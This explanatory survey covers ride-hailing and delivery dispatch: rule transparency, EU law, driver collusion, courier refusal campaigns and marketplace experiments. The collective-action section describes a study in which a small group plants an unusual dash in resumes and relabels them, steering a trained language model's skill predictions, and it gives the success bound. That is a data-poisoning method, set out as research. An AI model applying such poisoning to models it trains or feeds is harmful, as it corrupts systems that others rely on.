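Suppose a platform wants to give priority to drivers who would naturally accept at least 60 percent of offers. It knows that any driver would raise their acceptance rate by up to 25 percentage points to get priority, so it sets the cut-off at 85 percent. If drivers know the cut-off, those who naturally accept 60 to 84 percent raise their rate to 85, and the platform gives priority to exactly the drivers it wants. The table shows what happens if the platform keeps the cut-off secret.

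| Cut-off that drivers believe in | Deserving drivers who miss out |
|---|---|
| 85 percent (correct) | None |
| 90 percent | Those who naturally accept 60 to 64 percent, who think it's out of reach |
| 80 percent | Those who naturally accept 60 to 84 percent |

In the last row, drivers are wrong about the cut-off by only five points, but they stop at 80 percent and get nothing for the extra trips they took. Cut-offs of 80 and 85 treat few drivers differently at first, but the damage is large because so many drivers then move into the gap between them.

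Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive if the share of people who lose out through wrong guesses is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Suppose 10 percent lose out and the published rule would have been wrong about 4 percent of people. Rejecting people who did not deserve to pass corrects mistakes, but secrecy can remove at most 4 points of error this way, and it adds at least 6. Below that threshold the price of opacity can be negative, because wrong guesses may happen to cancel the rule's mistakes.

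One study tested the effect of keeping the rule secret, using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American lending site, and simulated borrowers who each learned the rule from a sample of past decisions. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when borrowers saw only a few decisions, and by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. With small samples, secrecy also denied roughly half of the qualified borrowers a loan they would have got under a published rule. Borrowers with few contacts on the site had fewer decisions to learn from, and a driver who doesn't read the forums would have the same problem.

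Frequent retraining makes a hidden rule even harder to guess. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. If each rule gets 0.9 times the weight of the one that replaced it, hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about ten.

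These results seem to conflict with the Nairobi experiment, where secrecy reduced errors. The Nairobi participants had little time to work out the secret rule, whereas Ghalme and colleagues assume that everyone forms a guess and acts on it. They also assume that the lender designs its rule as if borrowers knew it. This puts secrecy at a disadvantage, because a lender that could predict borrowers' guesses could adjust for them. Drivers who have months to share what they learn are probably more like the simulated borrowers than the Nairobi participants, though no study has measured how secrecy affects errors on a real platform.

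Disclosing a rule can also help when the behaviour it rewards is useful in itself. If couriers know that being close to a shop brings more orders, some will wait nearby and collect food sooner. They may not earn more, because they are competing for the same orders. Wang and Fielbaum cite a 2023 study by Wang, Huang and others, which similarly found that disclosing an algorithm often benefits the firm but not necessarily its users.

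A platform can reasonably keep its fraud checks secret even if it explains how it allocates work. Amazon could tell couriers that distance matters without explaining how it detects a phone hung in a tree to seem closer, since honest couriers have no use for that information.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), limits platforms' choice over what to tell workers about the rule. Article 2 covers any automated system that takes or supports decisions that significantly affect workers, including their access to jobs and the pay for each job. This clearly includes dispatch and pay policies.

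Under Article 9, platforms must tell workers:

- that they use such systems or are introducing them;
- which kinds of decisions the systems take or support;
- which data and main parameters the systems use, how much weight each parameter has relative to the others, and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the decisions;
- the grounds for suspending an account, refusing payment or taking similar steps.

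The platform must put this in writing, in plain language. Workers get a concise version by their first working day and again before any change that affects their working conditions. They can also ask for the detailed version, which their representatives get before the platform starts using the system. Article 11 adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions. These rights also cover self-employed workers.

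If Uber's pay system relied on drivers' past refusals, as Kala suspects, Article 9 would require Uber to tell its European drivers that it did. Other cases are less clear. DiDi's weight on the fare changes during the day, so the fare's "relative importance" depends on the time. It's also unclear whether a platform that retrains its model every week must notify workers every week.

Article 9 doesn't require platforms to show a trip's destination before the driver accepts, or to share information about demand. Wang and Fielbaum, drawing on work by legal scholars, read it as requiring platforms to disclose parameters and logic but not formulas. Under that reading, a platform might tell drivers that acceptance rates affect priority without giving the 85 percent cut-off. Drivers would know to accept more trips but not how many more, so they could stop at 80 percent and miss the cut-off.

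The 27 member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that only four did so on time. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted laws, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, based on the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

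Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch found that about half of the other 24 countries were debating bills, while eight, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that Germany's upper house had called on the government to present a draft before the deadline. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a late law on whistle-blowers. Meanwhile, drivers in most of the EU will generally have to wait for their new rights.

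### Drivers with AI assistants

Drivers could give a plain-language rule to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and ask it what to do. In October 2026, Wang and Fielbaum simulated a city in which every driver does this. A language model made each driver's decisions, with instructions to maximize that driver's net income. The simulation had 500 drivers and 52,461 trip requests based on Manhattan taxi records from one Wednesday in March 2016.

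The simulated platform pays idle drivers to move to other zones, and Wang and Fielbaum compared two policies for deciding when to offer this. Under the reactive policy, the platform finds where it has just lost requests for lack of a driver and sends one driver there for each lost request, by the shortest routes. Under the forecasting policy, it predicts demand for the next half hour and makes an offer only if it expects the extra commission to exceed the payment to the driver.

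The model received demand, fares and the pay for each offer in every run. In half the runs, it also received six paragraphs explaining the platform's rules in about the detail that Article 9 requires, so any difference between the two sets of runs came from that explanation.

| | Reactive, hidden | Reactive, disclosed | Forecasting, hidden | Forecasting, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to move declined | 78% | 25% | 81% | 27% |
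| Daily payments for moving | $8,000 | $11,400 | $2,100 | $2,700 |
| Daily commission | $156,000 | $154,100 | $153,000 | $154,000 |
| Daily platform profit | $148,000 | $142,600 | $151,000 | $151,300 |

Disclosure made drivers much more willing to do what the platform asked, possibly because they learned from the rules that a declined offer goes straight to another driver and never comes back. Drivers who didn't know this held out for higher pay. Under the reactive policy, the offers they accepted paid $7.60 on average, compared with $5.90 after disclosure.

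Drivers' cooperation reduced the reactive policy's profit by 3.7 percent. When the rule was secret, drivers turned down most offers of payment to relocate, but many then drove to busier zones anyway. About 930 of these unpaid trips a day went where the platform had wanted to send a driver. Once drivers knew the rule, they accepted the offers, so the platform had to pay for trips it had been getting for free.

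The extra payments didn't bring in extra passengers. Almost half of the increase in payments came after 8 p.m., when the reactive policy was still sending drivers to zones that had lost requests during the evening peak, and few riders were left when they arrived. The forecasting policy makes fewer and cheaper offers, and only where they are forecast to recover their cost. Its payments rose by about $600 a day and its commission by about $900, so its profit barely changed.

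The 3.7 percent loss may not carry over to other drivers. In a smaller test with three zones and ten drivers, Wang and Fielbaum also used a second language model to simulate the drivers. Disclosing the reactive rule lowered profit with the first model but raised it with the second. When the rule was secret, the second model's drivers moved around so much that they missed passengers, and knowing the rule made them stay put more often. Disclosing the forecasting rule raised profit with both models.

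The forecasting policy's advantage also depends on who uses an assistant. When 250 drivers had one and the other 250 obeyed the platform, disclosure lowered the forecasting policy's profit by about 0.6 percent, and the obedient drivers earned $7.40 a day less.

Real drivers would differ from the simulated ones in other ways. The model's input covered only the last half hour of a driver's history, so it couldn't learn a secret rule from experience. Disclosure would probably change less for a driver with thousands of trips. The simulated drivers also couldn't log off and, unlike many Uber drivers, they believed what the platform told them. The city test covered only one day and one language model. The test is a good way to find a policy that relies on drivers' ignorance, but it can't reliably estimate how much a particular platform would lose by disclosing its rule.

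### Lyft's guarantee and fare breakdown

A change Lyft made in February 2024 provides evidence from real drivers. Lyft guaranteed drivers at least 70 percent of what their riders paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees, and made up any shortfall. It also began showing drivers what the rider paid for each ride and how much Lyft kept. It still didn't tell drivers how it set fares or assigned trips.

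Lyft made the change in its major markets three months earlier than in the rest of the country. In *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) used this gap to compare drivers in Los Angeles with drivers in two neighbouring markets, drawing on data from more than 47 million rides. Lyft supplied the data but didn't pay for the research.

Estimates of the increase in drivers' weekly hours range from 8.6 to 33.3 percent across the four methods. Hours here include only the time from accepting a trip to drop-off, because the data don't show when drivers were waiting. Part of the increase could therefore come from busier shifts instead of longer ones.

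The higher estimates may also be inflated. A driver joined the programme by completing a trip in Los Angeles after the launch, so drivers were more likely to join in a week when they were working a lot anyway. Li and colleagues tried to correct for this, for example by comparing drivers who worked just inside and just outside the boundary. The 8.6 percent figure is less exposed to this problem. It compares the hours of 1,335 drivers who had worked only in Los Angeles and joined in the first week with their own hours a year earlier.

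To separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the fare breakdown, Li and colleagues looked at drivers who had received more than 70 percent in every week before the change. The guarantee wouldn't have raised these drivers' pay, so their response should mostly reflect the breakdown. Their hours rose by 30.7 percent, compared with 41.7 percent among drivers who had fallen below 70 percent at least once. On this reading, the breakdown accounts for about 31 points of the larger increase and the guarantee for the other 11.

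That split is uncertain, because a guarantee can reassure a driver who never needs it. Li and colleagues found a larger response among drivers whose hourly earnings had been steady, and suggest that these drivers value certainty. Also, the estimates for the two groups average about 40 percent when weighted by the number of drivers, but the same method gives 33.3 percent for all drivers together. The comparison is evidence that both changes mattered, but it isn't reliable enough to show which mattered more.

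Drivers also became slightly more selective. They cancelled 0.6 percent more often, and their riders waited about 2 percent longer for pickup. The share of their trips that began in busy areas rose by 17 percent. But in the busiest parts of Los Angeles, riders' waits fell by about 3 percent because more drivers were around.

Some of the extra hours may have come from Lyft's competitors. In preliminary results, Li and colleagues found a stronger response among drivers who also seemed to work for other platforms. If Uber had made the same change in the same week, Lyft would probably have gained fewer hours.

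## Handling coordinated action by workers

Most of the rules described so far assume that workers decide separately, as Lyft's drivers in Los Angeles did when choosing how many hours to work. An incentive compatible rule ensures that no worker gains by departing from it on their own, but a group of workers who depart from it together may still gain.

Surge pay can give drivers a reason to log off together. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, simulated 160 drivers who all work from one place. Outside rush hour, riders make two requests a minute and each round trip takes about half an hour, so roughly 60 drivers are busy and 100 are idle. Surge pay starts when fewer than 60 are idle. If one idle driver logs off, 99 remain and the fare stays the same, but if 50 log off, only 50 remain, the fare goes up, and the drivers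 who come back first collect the increase.

### Drivers who log off together

Some Uber drivers say they log off together to trigger surge pricing. *Hands on the Wheel* reports the practice from drivers' forum posts. Sophos News (2017) quotes an exchange in which one driver tells the others to "stay logged off until surge" and says that this happens every week. IBTimes UK's *Uber conspiracy* quotes the reply to a driver who asked why: "Less supply high demand = surge." Uber said the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed. The posts are good evidence that some drivers tried it, but they don't show how many joined in or how far fares rose.

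In 2019, local reporters described drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switching off their apps together in the evening. Schröder and colleagues, who use the airport as their confirmed case, recorded Uber's prices there and compared them with the number of seats on arriving planes, a rough measure of demand. Late in the evening, traffic was light and the ordinary fare was steady, but the surge fee repeatedly jumped and fell with no apparent link to arrivals. The peaks were all the same height because Uber had capped the surge after the press reports.

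The researchers then looked for the same pattern on 137 Uber routes in 59 urban areas. In June 2019 they collected about 28 million price estimates, watching each route for three to seven days. They separated slow price changes, which follow traffic, from sudden ones, which come from surges. The routes in Brussels and Johannesburg had no significant surges, and one in San Francisco had a few large ones. Six routes had price patterns much like Reagan's: two in New York and one each in Chicago, Montreal, Warsaw and Chennai.

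For these six routes, the researchers had prices but no record of drivers logging off. They say that confirming log-offs may require data on which drivers were online. A small pool of late-evening drivers might produce similar price jumps without any agreement, because a few trips in quick succession would leave almost nobody idle. The simulation reproduced the Reagan pattern, but the researchers had programmed its drivers to log off when this raised the group's earnings. The result therefore shows only that log-offs are enough to produce such prices.

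### When logging off pays

Schröder and colleagues explain the incentive with an example of two drivers who share between one and two customers on average. Suppose the ordinary fare is $20 and the surge can add up to $10, depending on how far the number of drivers online falls short of demand. A driver who logs off can return moments later and take a trip at the higher fare before the price adjusts. But if only one driver logs off, the other gets the first customer. The table shows a driver's average earnings.

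| | 1.2 customers | 1.6 customers | 1.8 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | $12.00 | $16.00 | $18.00 |
| This driver logs off alone | $4.33 | $14.25 | $19.56 |
| Only the other driver logs off | $21.67 | $23.75 | $24.44 |
| Both log off | $18.00 | $24.00 | $27.00 |

With 1.2 customers, each driver does better by staying online, whatever the other does. The drivers would probably break an agreement to log off, even though both would gain from keeping it. With 1.6 customers, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. With 1.8, each does better by logging off, whatever the other does, so they hardly need an agreement.

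Coordinated log-offs earn drivers less if riders give up when the fare rises, so capping the surge, the obvious remedy, can make log-offs profitable. Suppose there are 1.8 customers at the ordinary fare and each extra dollar puts off 2 percent of them. With a maximum surge of $40, two drivers who both log off lose four fifths of their customers and average $10.80 each, compared with $18 if they stay online. With a $10 cap, they lose only a fifth of their customers and average $21.60 each. The cap therefore gives them a reason to agree to log off, although each could still earn more by breaking the agreement.

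Schröder and colleagues warn that caps can backfire like this when demand is very sensitive to price. They suggest shared rides, which need fewer drivers, and better public transport, which gives riders an alternative. Paying surge as a fixed sum wouldn't solve the problem, because their model already adds the surge to the fare.

In the model Tripathy, Bai and Heese (2023) present in *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms*, drivers are more likely to collude when riders are moderately sensitive to waiting. If riders keep requesting trips anyway, the platform may profit from the higher fares and would then have little reason to intervene. For cases where the platform loses, they propose either a bonus that makes colluding pointless or a freeze that stops drivers who have switched off the app from switching it back on for a set time. The bonus costs the platform money, but they find that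 a freeze of the right length ends the collusion at no direct cost.

In the last column of the table, drivers who log off together gain $9 each. A driver who normally earns $30 an hour would lose that much in an 18-minute freeze, and would probably miss the surge too. But the freeze would also apply to drivers who log off for a toilet break or whose phones crash.

### Refusing orders under $7

In 2019 two DoorDash couriers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They believed that when a courier declined an order, DoorDash offered it to another courier for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents by their own estimate. They asked couriers in Facebook groups to refuse everything under $7. Since the raise goes to whoever gets the next offer, a courier who refuses alone mostly helps somebody else.

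*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models a campaign in which participating couriers refuse any order that pays less than $7. Other couriers accept any pay. One order arrives each minute, and the platform offers it to a randomly chosen idle courier, starting at $4. After each refusal, the platform adds 25 cents and again picks an idle courier at random, possibly the same one. Each order takes 30 minutes and costs the courier $3.60 in driving (six miles at 60 cents a mile).

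The pay reaches $7 only after 12 refusals in a row. If a share q of the idle couriers are participants, then:

chance that a participant takes the order = q¹³

When nine tenths of the idle couriers are participants, the chance is about 25 percent. When half are, it is about one in 8,000.

The group's success therefore depends on how many couriers are idle. Thirty couriers can carry every order. With 30 or fewer, at most one is idle when an order arrives, so a participant who refuses the order is offered it again until it pays $7. With 60 couriers, the platform can usually find somebody outside the group to take the order. The table gives earnings per hour after driving costs. The two figures marked "about" are rough calculations from the model's rules.

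| | 30 couriers | 60 couriers, half of them participating |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| Participants | $6.80 | about $0.90 |
| Other couriers | $0.80 | about $2.40 |

In the shortage, each courier carries two orders an hour. Participants clear $3.40 on each order and nonparticipants clear 40 cents, so everyone has a reason to join. In the surplus, a participant gets an order only every four hours or so, while nonparticipants carry about 1.7 an hour at roughly $5 each, because participants have already refused many of those orders. Both groups earn more than they would without the campaign, but those who stay out gain more, which economists call free riding. Strikes have the same weakness, since a driver who keeps working has less competition.

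Sigg and colleagues prove that the campaign always raises couriers' average earnings in their model. When there is a surplus of couriers, those who join can still earn more if the surplus is small and the group is large. A smaller group was enough when the model had the platform offer each order only to a few nearby couriers.

They also suggest that participants work in shifts to reduce the surplus. If all 60 couriers participate and work the same six hours, each carries one $7 order an hour and clears $3.40. If they split into two shifts of 30, each carries two an hour and clears $6.80, provided orders arrive at the same rate all day. But if only 30 of the 60 participate and they split into two shifts, only 15 of the 45 couriers working at any time refuse low offers. In the simulations, adding shifts helped only once the group of participants was large enough, and a bigger surplus required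 a bigger group.

The model leaves out several ways the campaign could fail. In the model, orders never expire while couriers refuse them, and the platform never lowers the starting pay or bans couriers who refuse too often.

There is little evidence from real couriers. Sigg and colleagues cite an experiment by members of a drivers' Facebook group, in which those who accepted every order made $12.41 an hour before costs and those who refused low-paying orders made $21.15. But couriers can earn more simply by choosing better-paid orders, so the result doesn't show that refusals raised the pay offered.

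A post by James Farrar, who founded Worker Info Exchange, is more direct evidence of rising offers. Farrar reported refusing a Deliveroo job for 90 minutes while the offer rose from £6.04 to £9.20. That is a 52 percent increase, but an extra £3.16 is poor pay for 90 minutes of waiting.

### Teaching a learned rule

In the #DeclineNow model, refusals raise the pay for one order but never change the rule. When a platform learns its rule from data, however, workers can change the rule by changing the data.

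Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, tested how large a group must be to influence a model by coordinating changes to its members' data. They trained a language model to label resumes with skills, using almost 30,000 resumes from a freelancing platform. They then simulated a group whose members inserted an unusual dash every 20 words and changed the label on their own resumes to a chosen skill, such as web developer. The group aimed to make the model assign that skill to any resume containing the dash.

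The strategy worked consistently with fewer than 125 altered resumes out of 25,000, or under 0.5 percent. When members could change only the text, the group needed about a tenth of the resumes that already had the chosen skill label. Even then, it couldn't reliably make that skill the model's top prediction.

For a perfectly trained classifier, Hardt and colleagues prove that:

success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ

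α is the group's share of the data, and ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary data that contains the signal, such as the dash. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the signal is associated with some other label in ordinary data. If the group is 0.5 percent of the data and one ordinary record in 10,000 contains the signal, the success rate is at least 98 percent, even when Δ is 1. If one ordinary record in 100 contains it, the formula gives no guarantee.

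A small group can succeed here because it supplies nearly all the evidence about a rare signal, and people outside the group don't contradict it. In the #DeclineNow model, by contrast, any outsider can end a run of refusals by accepting the order. Participants there also have to start again with each new order, while a learned association lasts at least until the next retraining. Training the model for longer doesn't protect the platform either, since the group in the resume experiments had more success when the model did so.

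Couriers control whether they accept an order, which is what an acceptance model learns to predict. They could therefore influence the model even though they can't hide a dash in a delivery, as one can in a resume. If most couriers near one restaurant refused its orders below $7, the model could learn to expect refusals there, even if those couriers were a tiny share of the city's total. The resume experiment doesn't show how a dispatcher would use that prediction. The platform might raise the pay or send the orders to couriers outside the group.

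Free riding is a problem here too. Hardt and colleagues describe a simple case in which joining has a cost c and people who stay out still receive a share γ of the members' benefit. Joining pays when:

benefit to members > c/(1 − γ)

Suppose joining a coordinated group costs a courier $20 a week in lost orders, and couriers who stay out still get 60 percent of the benefit that members get. A courier then gains by joining only once the group is large enough to bring each member more than $50 a week, before subtracting the $20. Until the group reaches that size, organizers need some other way to recruit people, such as paying them.

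### Mistakes and rival groups

These results assume that every member follows the instructions. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the resume experiment with members who made mistakes, such as inserting the wrong symbol or choosing the wrong label. In a group that made up 0.5 percent of the data, frequent mistakes in both the symbol and the label cut the success rate from nearly 100 percent to below 60 percent. Mistakes in the symbol alone lowered the rate much less at that group size.

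Karan and colleagues also found that a group of 0.25 percent with a 10 percent error rate did better than a group of 0.5 percent with a 40 percent error rate. Among 25,000 resumes, the smaller group would have about 56 correct ones and the larger group 75. Since the larger group did worse despite having more correct resumes, the mistakes themselves must have done harm. An organizer may therefore gain more from clearer instructions than from extra recruits.

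Other groups can reduce a group's success even more. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports that a group with nearly 100 percent success on its own can drop to almost 25 percent when others act at the same time.

In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) work out when groups help or hinder each other. Groups that attach the same label to the same signal count as one large group. If groups use unrelated signals, each can rely only on its own size. Groups of equal size that attach different labels to the same signal can cancel each other out.

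In one simulation, four groups together altered 40 percent of the records. The average success rate that the theory could guarantee was 97 percent when the groups were similar in size and had the same aim, and close to zero when they had different aims.

Groups of couriers could unintentionally send the platform's model mixed signals. If one group near a restaurant agreed on a minimum of $7 and another on $9, both would refuse orders below $7 and so support each other. Between $7 and $9, however, one group would accept orders that the other refused.

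### Unreliable service or a way to bargain

Coordinated action makes a platform's service less reliable. Riders wait longer or pay more during a log-off, and refusals can delay food deliveries to customers who have no part in the dispute. A log-off also distorts the platform's records, as false locations do, because the shortage is staged. A dispatcher trained on those records could keep too many drivers at the airport in the evening.

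Acting together may be workers' only way to negotiate. Federal labour law in the United States doesn't give independent contractors the right to bargain collectively, and a single courier has little hope of persuading DoorDash to change its pay. With the costs used in Sigg and colleagues' model, a $4 order leaves a courier with 40 cents for half an hour's work, so refusing it is reasonable even without a campaign.

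Drivers who log off until the fare rises are often willing to work for the ordinary fare, and they create a false shortage to get more. Couriers who refuse a $4 order, by contrast, may simply think it pays too little. Their $7 minimum is still a bargaining position, though, and some members would probably accept less if they were acting alone.

A platform can look for planned log-offs and agreed minimums in its records. A planned log-off would appear as many drivers in the same place leaving the app within minutes of each other and returning once the surge began. An agreed minimum would appear as a jump in acceptance at exactly $7, although screening apps set to the same figure could also cause one.

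A short freeze on logging back in is a reasonable response to the log-offs. For the refusals, the platform could stop raising the pay on declined orders or ban couriers who refuse too often, but the order would still pay $4 either way. Raising the starting pay or negotiating a minimum with couriers would probably cost the platform more, but it would address the complaint that started the campaign.

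## Measuring a policy after workers have adjusted

A platform that freezes drivers who log off together, or raises couriers' starting pay, still has to find out whether the change worked. The usual way to test a change to an app is to give it to a random half of users and compare the two halves. This test often fails for changes to dispatch or pay because workers compete for the same jobs.

### Two groups, one pool of requests

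Suppose a district gets 60 requests an hour and has more than enough drivers to serve them. The platform offers a random half of the city's drivers a bonus for waiting there. These drivers now serve 40 of the requests, and the rest serve 20. Riders still take 60 trips, as they did before, even though comparing the two groups suggests that the bonus doubles a driver's trips. Statisticians call this problem interference, because treating some people changes the results of others.

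Lyft measured how large the error can be. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021) describes a trial of a bonus for moving to busy areas. On some days nobody received the bonus, and on other days a random half of users did. Comparing the two halves suggested that the bonus raised bookings by 39.7 percent, while comparing days with and without the bonus suggested an increase of 1.6 percent.

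Lyft's researchers also tried to correct the first comparison. For a rider with five bonus drivers and three other drivers nearby, the researchers estimated that there would have been ten drivers nearby if everyone had the bonus and six if nobody did. They then used a model to predict how likely the rider was to request a trip in each case. The estimated effect was 1.2 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the result of comparing days.

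Interference can also hide a benefit. If a better dispatcher spreads drivers more evenly around a city, riders matched by the old dispatcher get shorter waits too, so the difference between the groups shrinks.

Sometimes a platform can reduce the bias by splitting the other side of the market. Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, recommend randomizing whichever side is scarcer. When drivers are plentiful, two groups of riders hardly compete for cars, so comparing the riders gives a less biased estimate. Splitting the larger side adds little useful data, because most of its extra members never get a match. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, splitting the scarcer side greatly reduces the bias without making the estimate much noisier.

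The model fits lodging better than ride-hailing. In the model, listings accept every booking, and a booked listing stays booked for the rest of the period studied. A city can also have too many drivers at noon and too few at six, so the better side of the market to split may change within a day.

### Switching the whole market

A switchback experiment avoids splitting the market by putting everyone in a city under the same policy at the same time. Azagirre and colleagues explain Lyft's design with one-hour periods. Lyft picks the policy for the first hour at random and uses the opposite policy in the second. It then makes a new random choice for the third hour, and so on. The next week, it reverses every assignment. Each region gets its own schedule, which might begin like this:

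| Monday | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12–1 a.m. | Old policy (random) | New policy |
| 1–2 a.m. | New policy | Old policy |
| 2–3 a.m. | New policy (random) | Old policy |
| 3–4 a.m. | Old policy | New policy |

Each policy therefore runs once in every hour of the week, so a busy Friday evening doesn't favour either one. Lyft discards the data just before and just after each switch, when the results may reflect both policies.

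One-hour periods were too short for the new dispatcher. It could move drivers downtown only by giving them trips that ended there, so it had to wait for riders going that way. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, and Lyft needed periods of more than four hours. A week has 168 one-hour periods but only 28 six-hour ones, and a platform that discarded the first three hours of each six-hour period would also lose half its data.

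That loss matters because the effects are small. *A Two-Armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical gain from a new dispatch policy at 0.5 to 2 percent. Tests usually last no more than a few weeks, so they yield only a few hundred hourly or half-hourly observations.

Choosing a period length therefore involves a trade-off. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) recommends switching less often to reduce carryover, the effect of one period's policy on the next period's results. But neighbouring hours tend to share weather and traffic, so frequent switching makes the comparison more precise. In simulations based on two 40-day sets of ride-hailing records, *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) found a clear advantage for frequent switching when the new policy had no effect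 or raised results by 2 percent. Many real dispatch gains are about that size. A platform should first measure how long its market takes to settle, as Lyft did, and then use the shortest period that leaves enough data after the market has settled.

### Changes that take weeks

Even a six-hour period is far too short for a driver to learn a new policy. Drivers work under both policies during the test, so their habits and their decisions to work more hours or quit reflect a mixture of the two. If the new policy would eventually attract 10 percent more drivers, those drivers would also be on the road during the old policy's periods, and the comparison would miss their effect.

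DiDi's and Lyft's headline gains share this limitation. When Lyft's researchers tested their positioning bonus, they decided against a switchback partly because they wanted to know how drivers would respond to continuous use. A switchback would also have made the bonus's new screen repeatedly appear and disappear.

Newer designs can handle some carryover, but usually only over a short time. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) assigns policies across many regions and draws new assignments each period, keeping the groups similar in their past results. One version compares regions that have just spent two consecutive periods under the same policy. This helps if a policy's effects fade after one period, but not if couriers take two months to learn the policy.

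In many online businesses, a short test is good enough. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, including staff from Uber and Lyft. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, and participants thought benefits rarely turn into losses later. The paper cites a Netflix analysis of 200 tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

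Pricing was one of the exceptions they identified. The workshop also focused on changes such as a new ranking of posts or videos. One user's extra viewing doesn't leave less for others, whereas a driver's extra hour leaves less work for other drivers.

### What happened when Uber changed its fares

The best evidence on how long a market takes to adjust comes from *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023), which studied UberX, Uber's standard service, in 36 US cities over 138 weeks from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed the base fare several times in every city, including large cuts in many cities in January 2015 and January 2016. The study tracked the price of a typical six-mile, 16-minute trip without surge pay, and compared cities where this price had changed with other cities in the same week, allowing for each city's usual level and long-run trend.

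They describe the results in terms of a fare increase, although their data include more cuts than increases. When they analysed cuts and increases separately, the effects were similar in size.

After a 10 percent increase, drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6 percent in the first week. Drivers then worked more hours, while riders took fewer trips. By the eighth week, the estimated gain in hourly earnings was about 1 percent. The lasting effects, estimated over the whole period, were:

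| Measure | Effect of a 10 percent fare increase |
|---|---|
| Drivers' hourly earnings | Up 0.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval that includes zero |
| Utilization | Down about 7 percent |
| Average surge multiplier | Down about 2 percent |
| Riders' waiting time | Down about 6 percent |
| Hours spent carrying passengers | Down about 2.5 percent |

A driver's hourly earnings are roughly the base fare for an hour with a passenger, times the surge multiplier, times utilization. The changes nearly cancel:

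1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93 ≈ 1.003

Suppose a driver earns $40 for each hour with a passenger and has a passenger half the time, so she averages $20 an hour. After the increase, an hour with a passenger pays $43.12, but she has a passenger only 46.5 percent of the time and averages $20.05 an hour. This calculation gives a gain of 0.3 percent instead of 0.7 percent because the researchers estimated each effect separately and the figures are rounded.

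The table also gives a rough idea of how much more drivers worked. If passenger hours fell by 2.5 percent and utilization by 7 percent, logged-in hours must have risen by about 5 percent. Longer hours per driver contributed more to this increase than the rise in the number of drivers.

A two-week test in whole cities would have greatly overstated the lasting gain in earnings. If the gain fell evenly from 6 percent in week one to 1 percent in week eight, it would average about 5.6 percent over the first two weeks. For the driver earning $20 an hour, that is an extra $1.13 an hour, compared with a lasting gain of 14 cents. Sigerson and colleagues found that the early value of a measure is often hard to beat as a forecast of its later value, but here it would have been about eight times too high.

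A longer test on a small group of drivers wouldn't have shown the fall in earnings, because their extra hours would have barely reduced anyone's utilization. A test can show the fall only if it covers a whole market and runs long enough for drivers to adjust their hours.

The fare increase did have lasting effects. Riders waited less because more idle cars were nearby, but they still took fewer trips, so Hall and colleagues conclude that they were probably worse off. Drivers were probably somewhat better off, since they chose to work more. A platform would judge the increase a success if it looked only at riders' waits and a failure if it looked only at utilization.

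### How far to trust the Uber study

Hall and Knoepfle were employees and shareholders of Uber, and Horton's spouse had been both. Under the research contract, nobody could review the manuscript before release. The conclusion is convenient for Uber because it suggests that fare cuts have little effect on drivers' hourly earnings in the long run. The 2023 version is a working paper, which Hall and colleagues list as under revision for a journal.

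Uber also chose when and where to change fares, mainly in response to utilization. If it had cut fares in cities where earnings were about to recover anyway, the cuts would look less harmful than they were. Hall and colleagues found no sign of such trends in the 15 weeks before the changes. Adding data on local unemployment or Uber's market share hardly changed the results. These checks make the main pattern credible, though randomly timed fare changes would have provided stronger evidence.

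The earnings figures exclude fuel and other costs. They are also citywide averages, so they don't show how a full-time driver fared when new drivers arrived. Lyft may also have matched some of Uber's fare changes. If so, the study measures what happens when fares change across the industry, and a platform that raised pay alone might attract even more drivers.

Adjustment won't always take eight weeks, either. Uber has since separated riders' prices from drivers' pay, and a confusing dispatch rule could take longer to learn than a fare increase. Eight weeks is a sensible minimum for a pay experiment, but a platform should keep measuring until the results stop changing.

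### Small changes in pay

Testing a large fare increase on whole cities is expensive. Wager and Xu (2019) propose in *Experimenting in Equilibrium* to randomly raise or lower each worker's rate slightly instead. If the current rate is $10 a job, a random half of workers might get $10.05 and the rest $9.95. The average stays at $10, so the total number of people working barely changes. Comparing the two groups shows how one worker responds to pay when the rest of the market stays the same.

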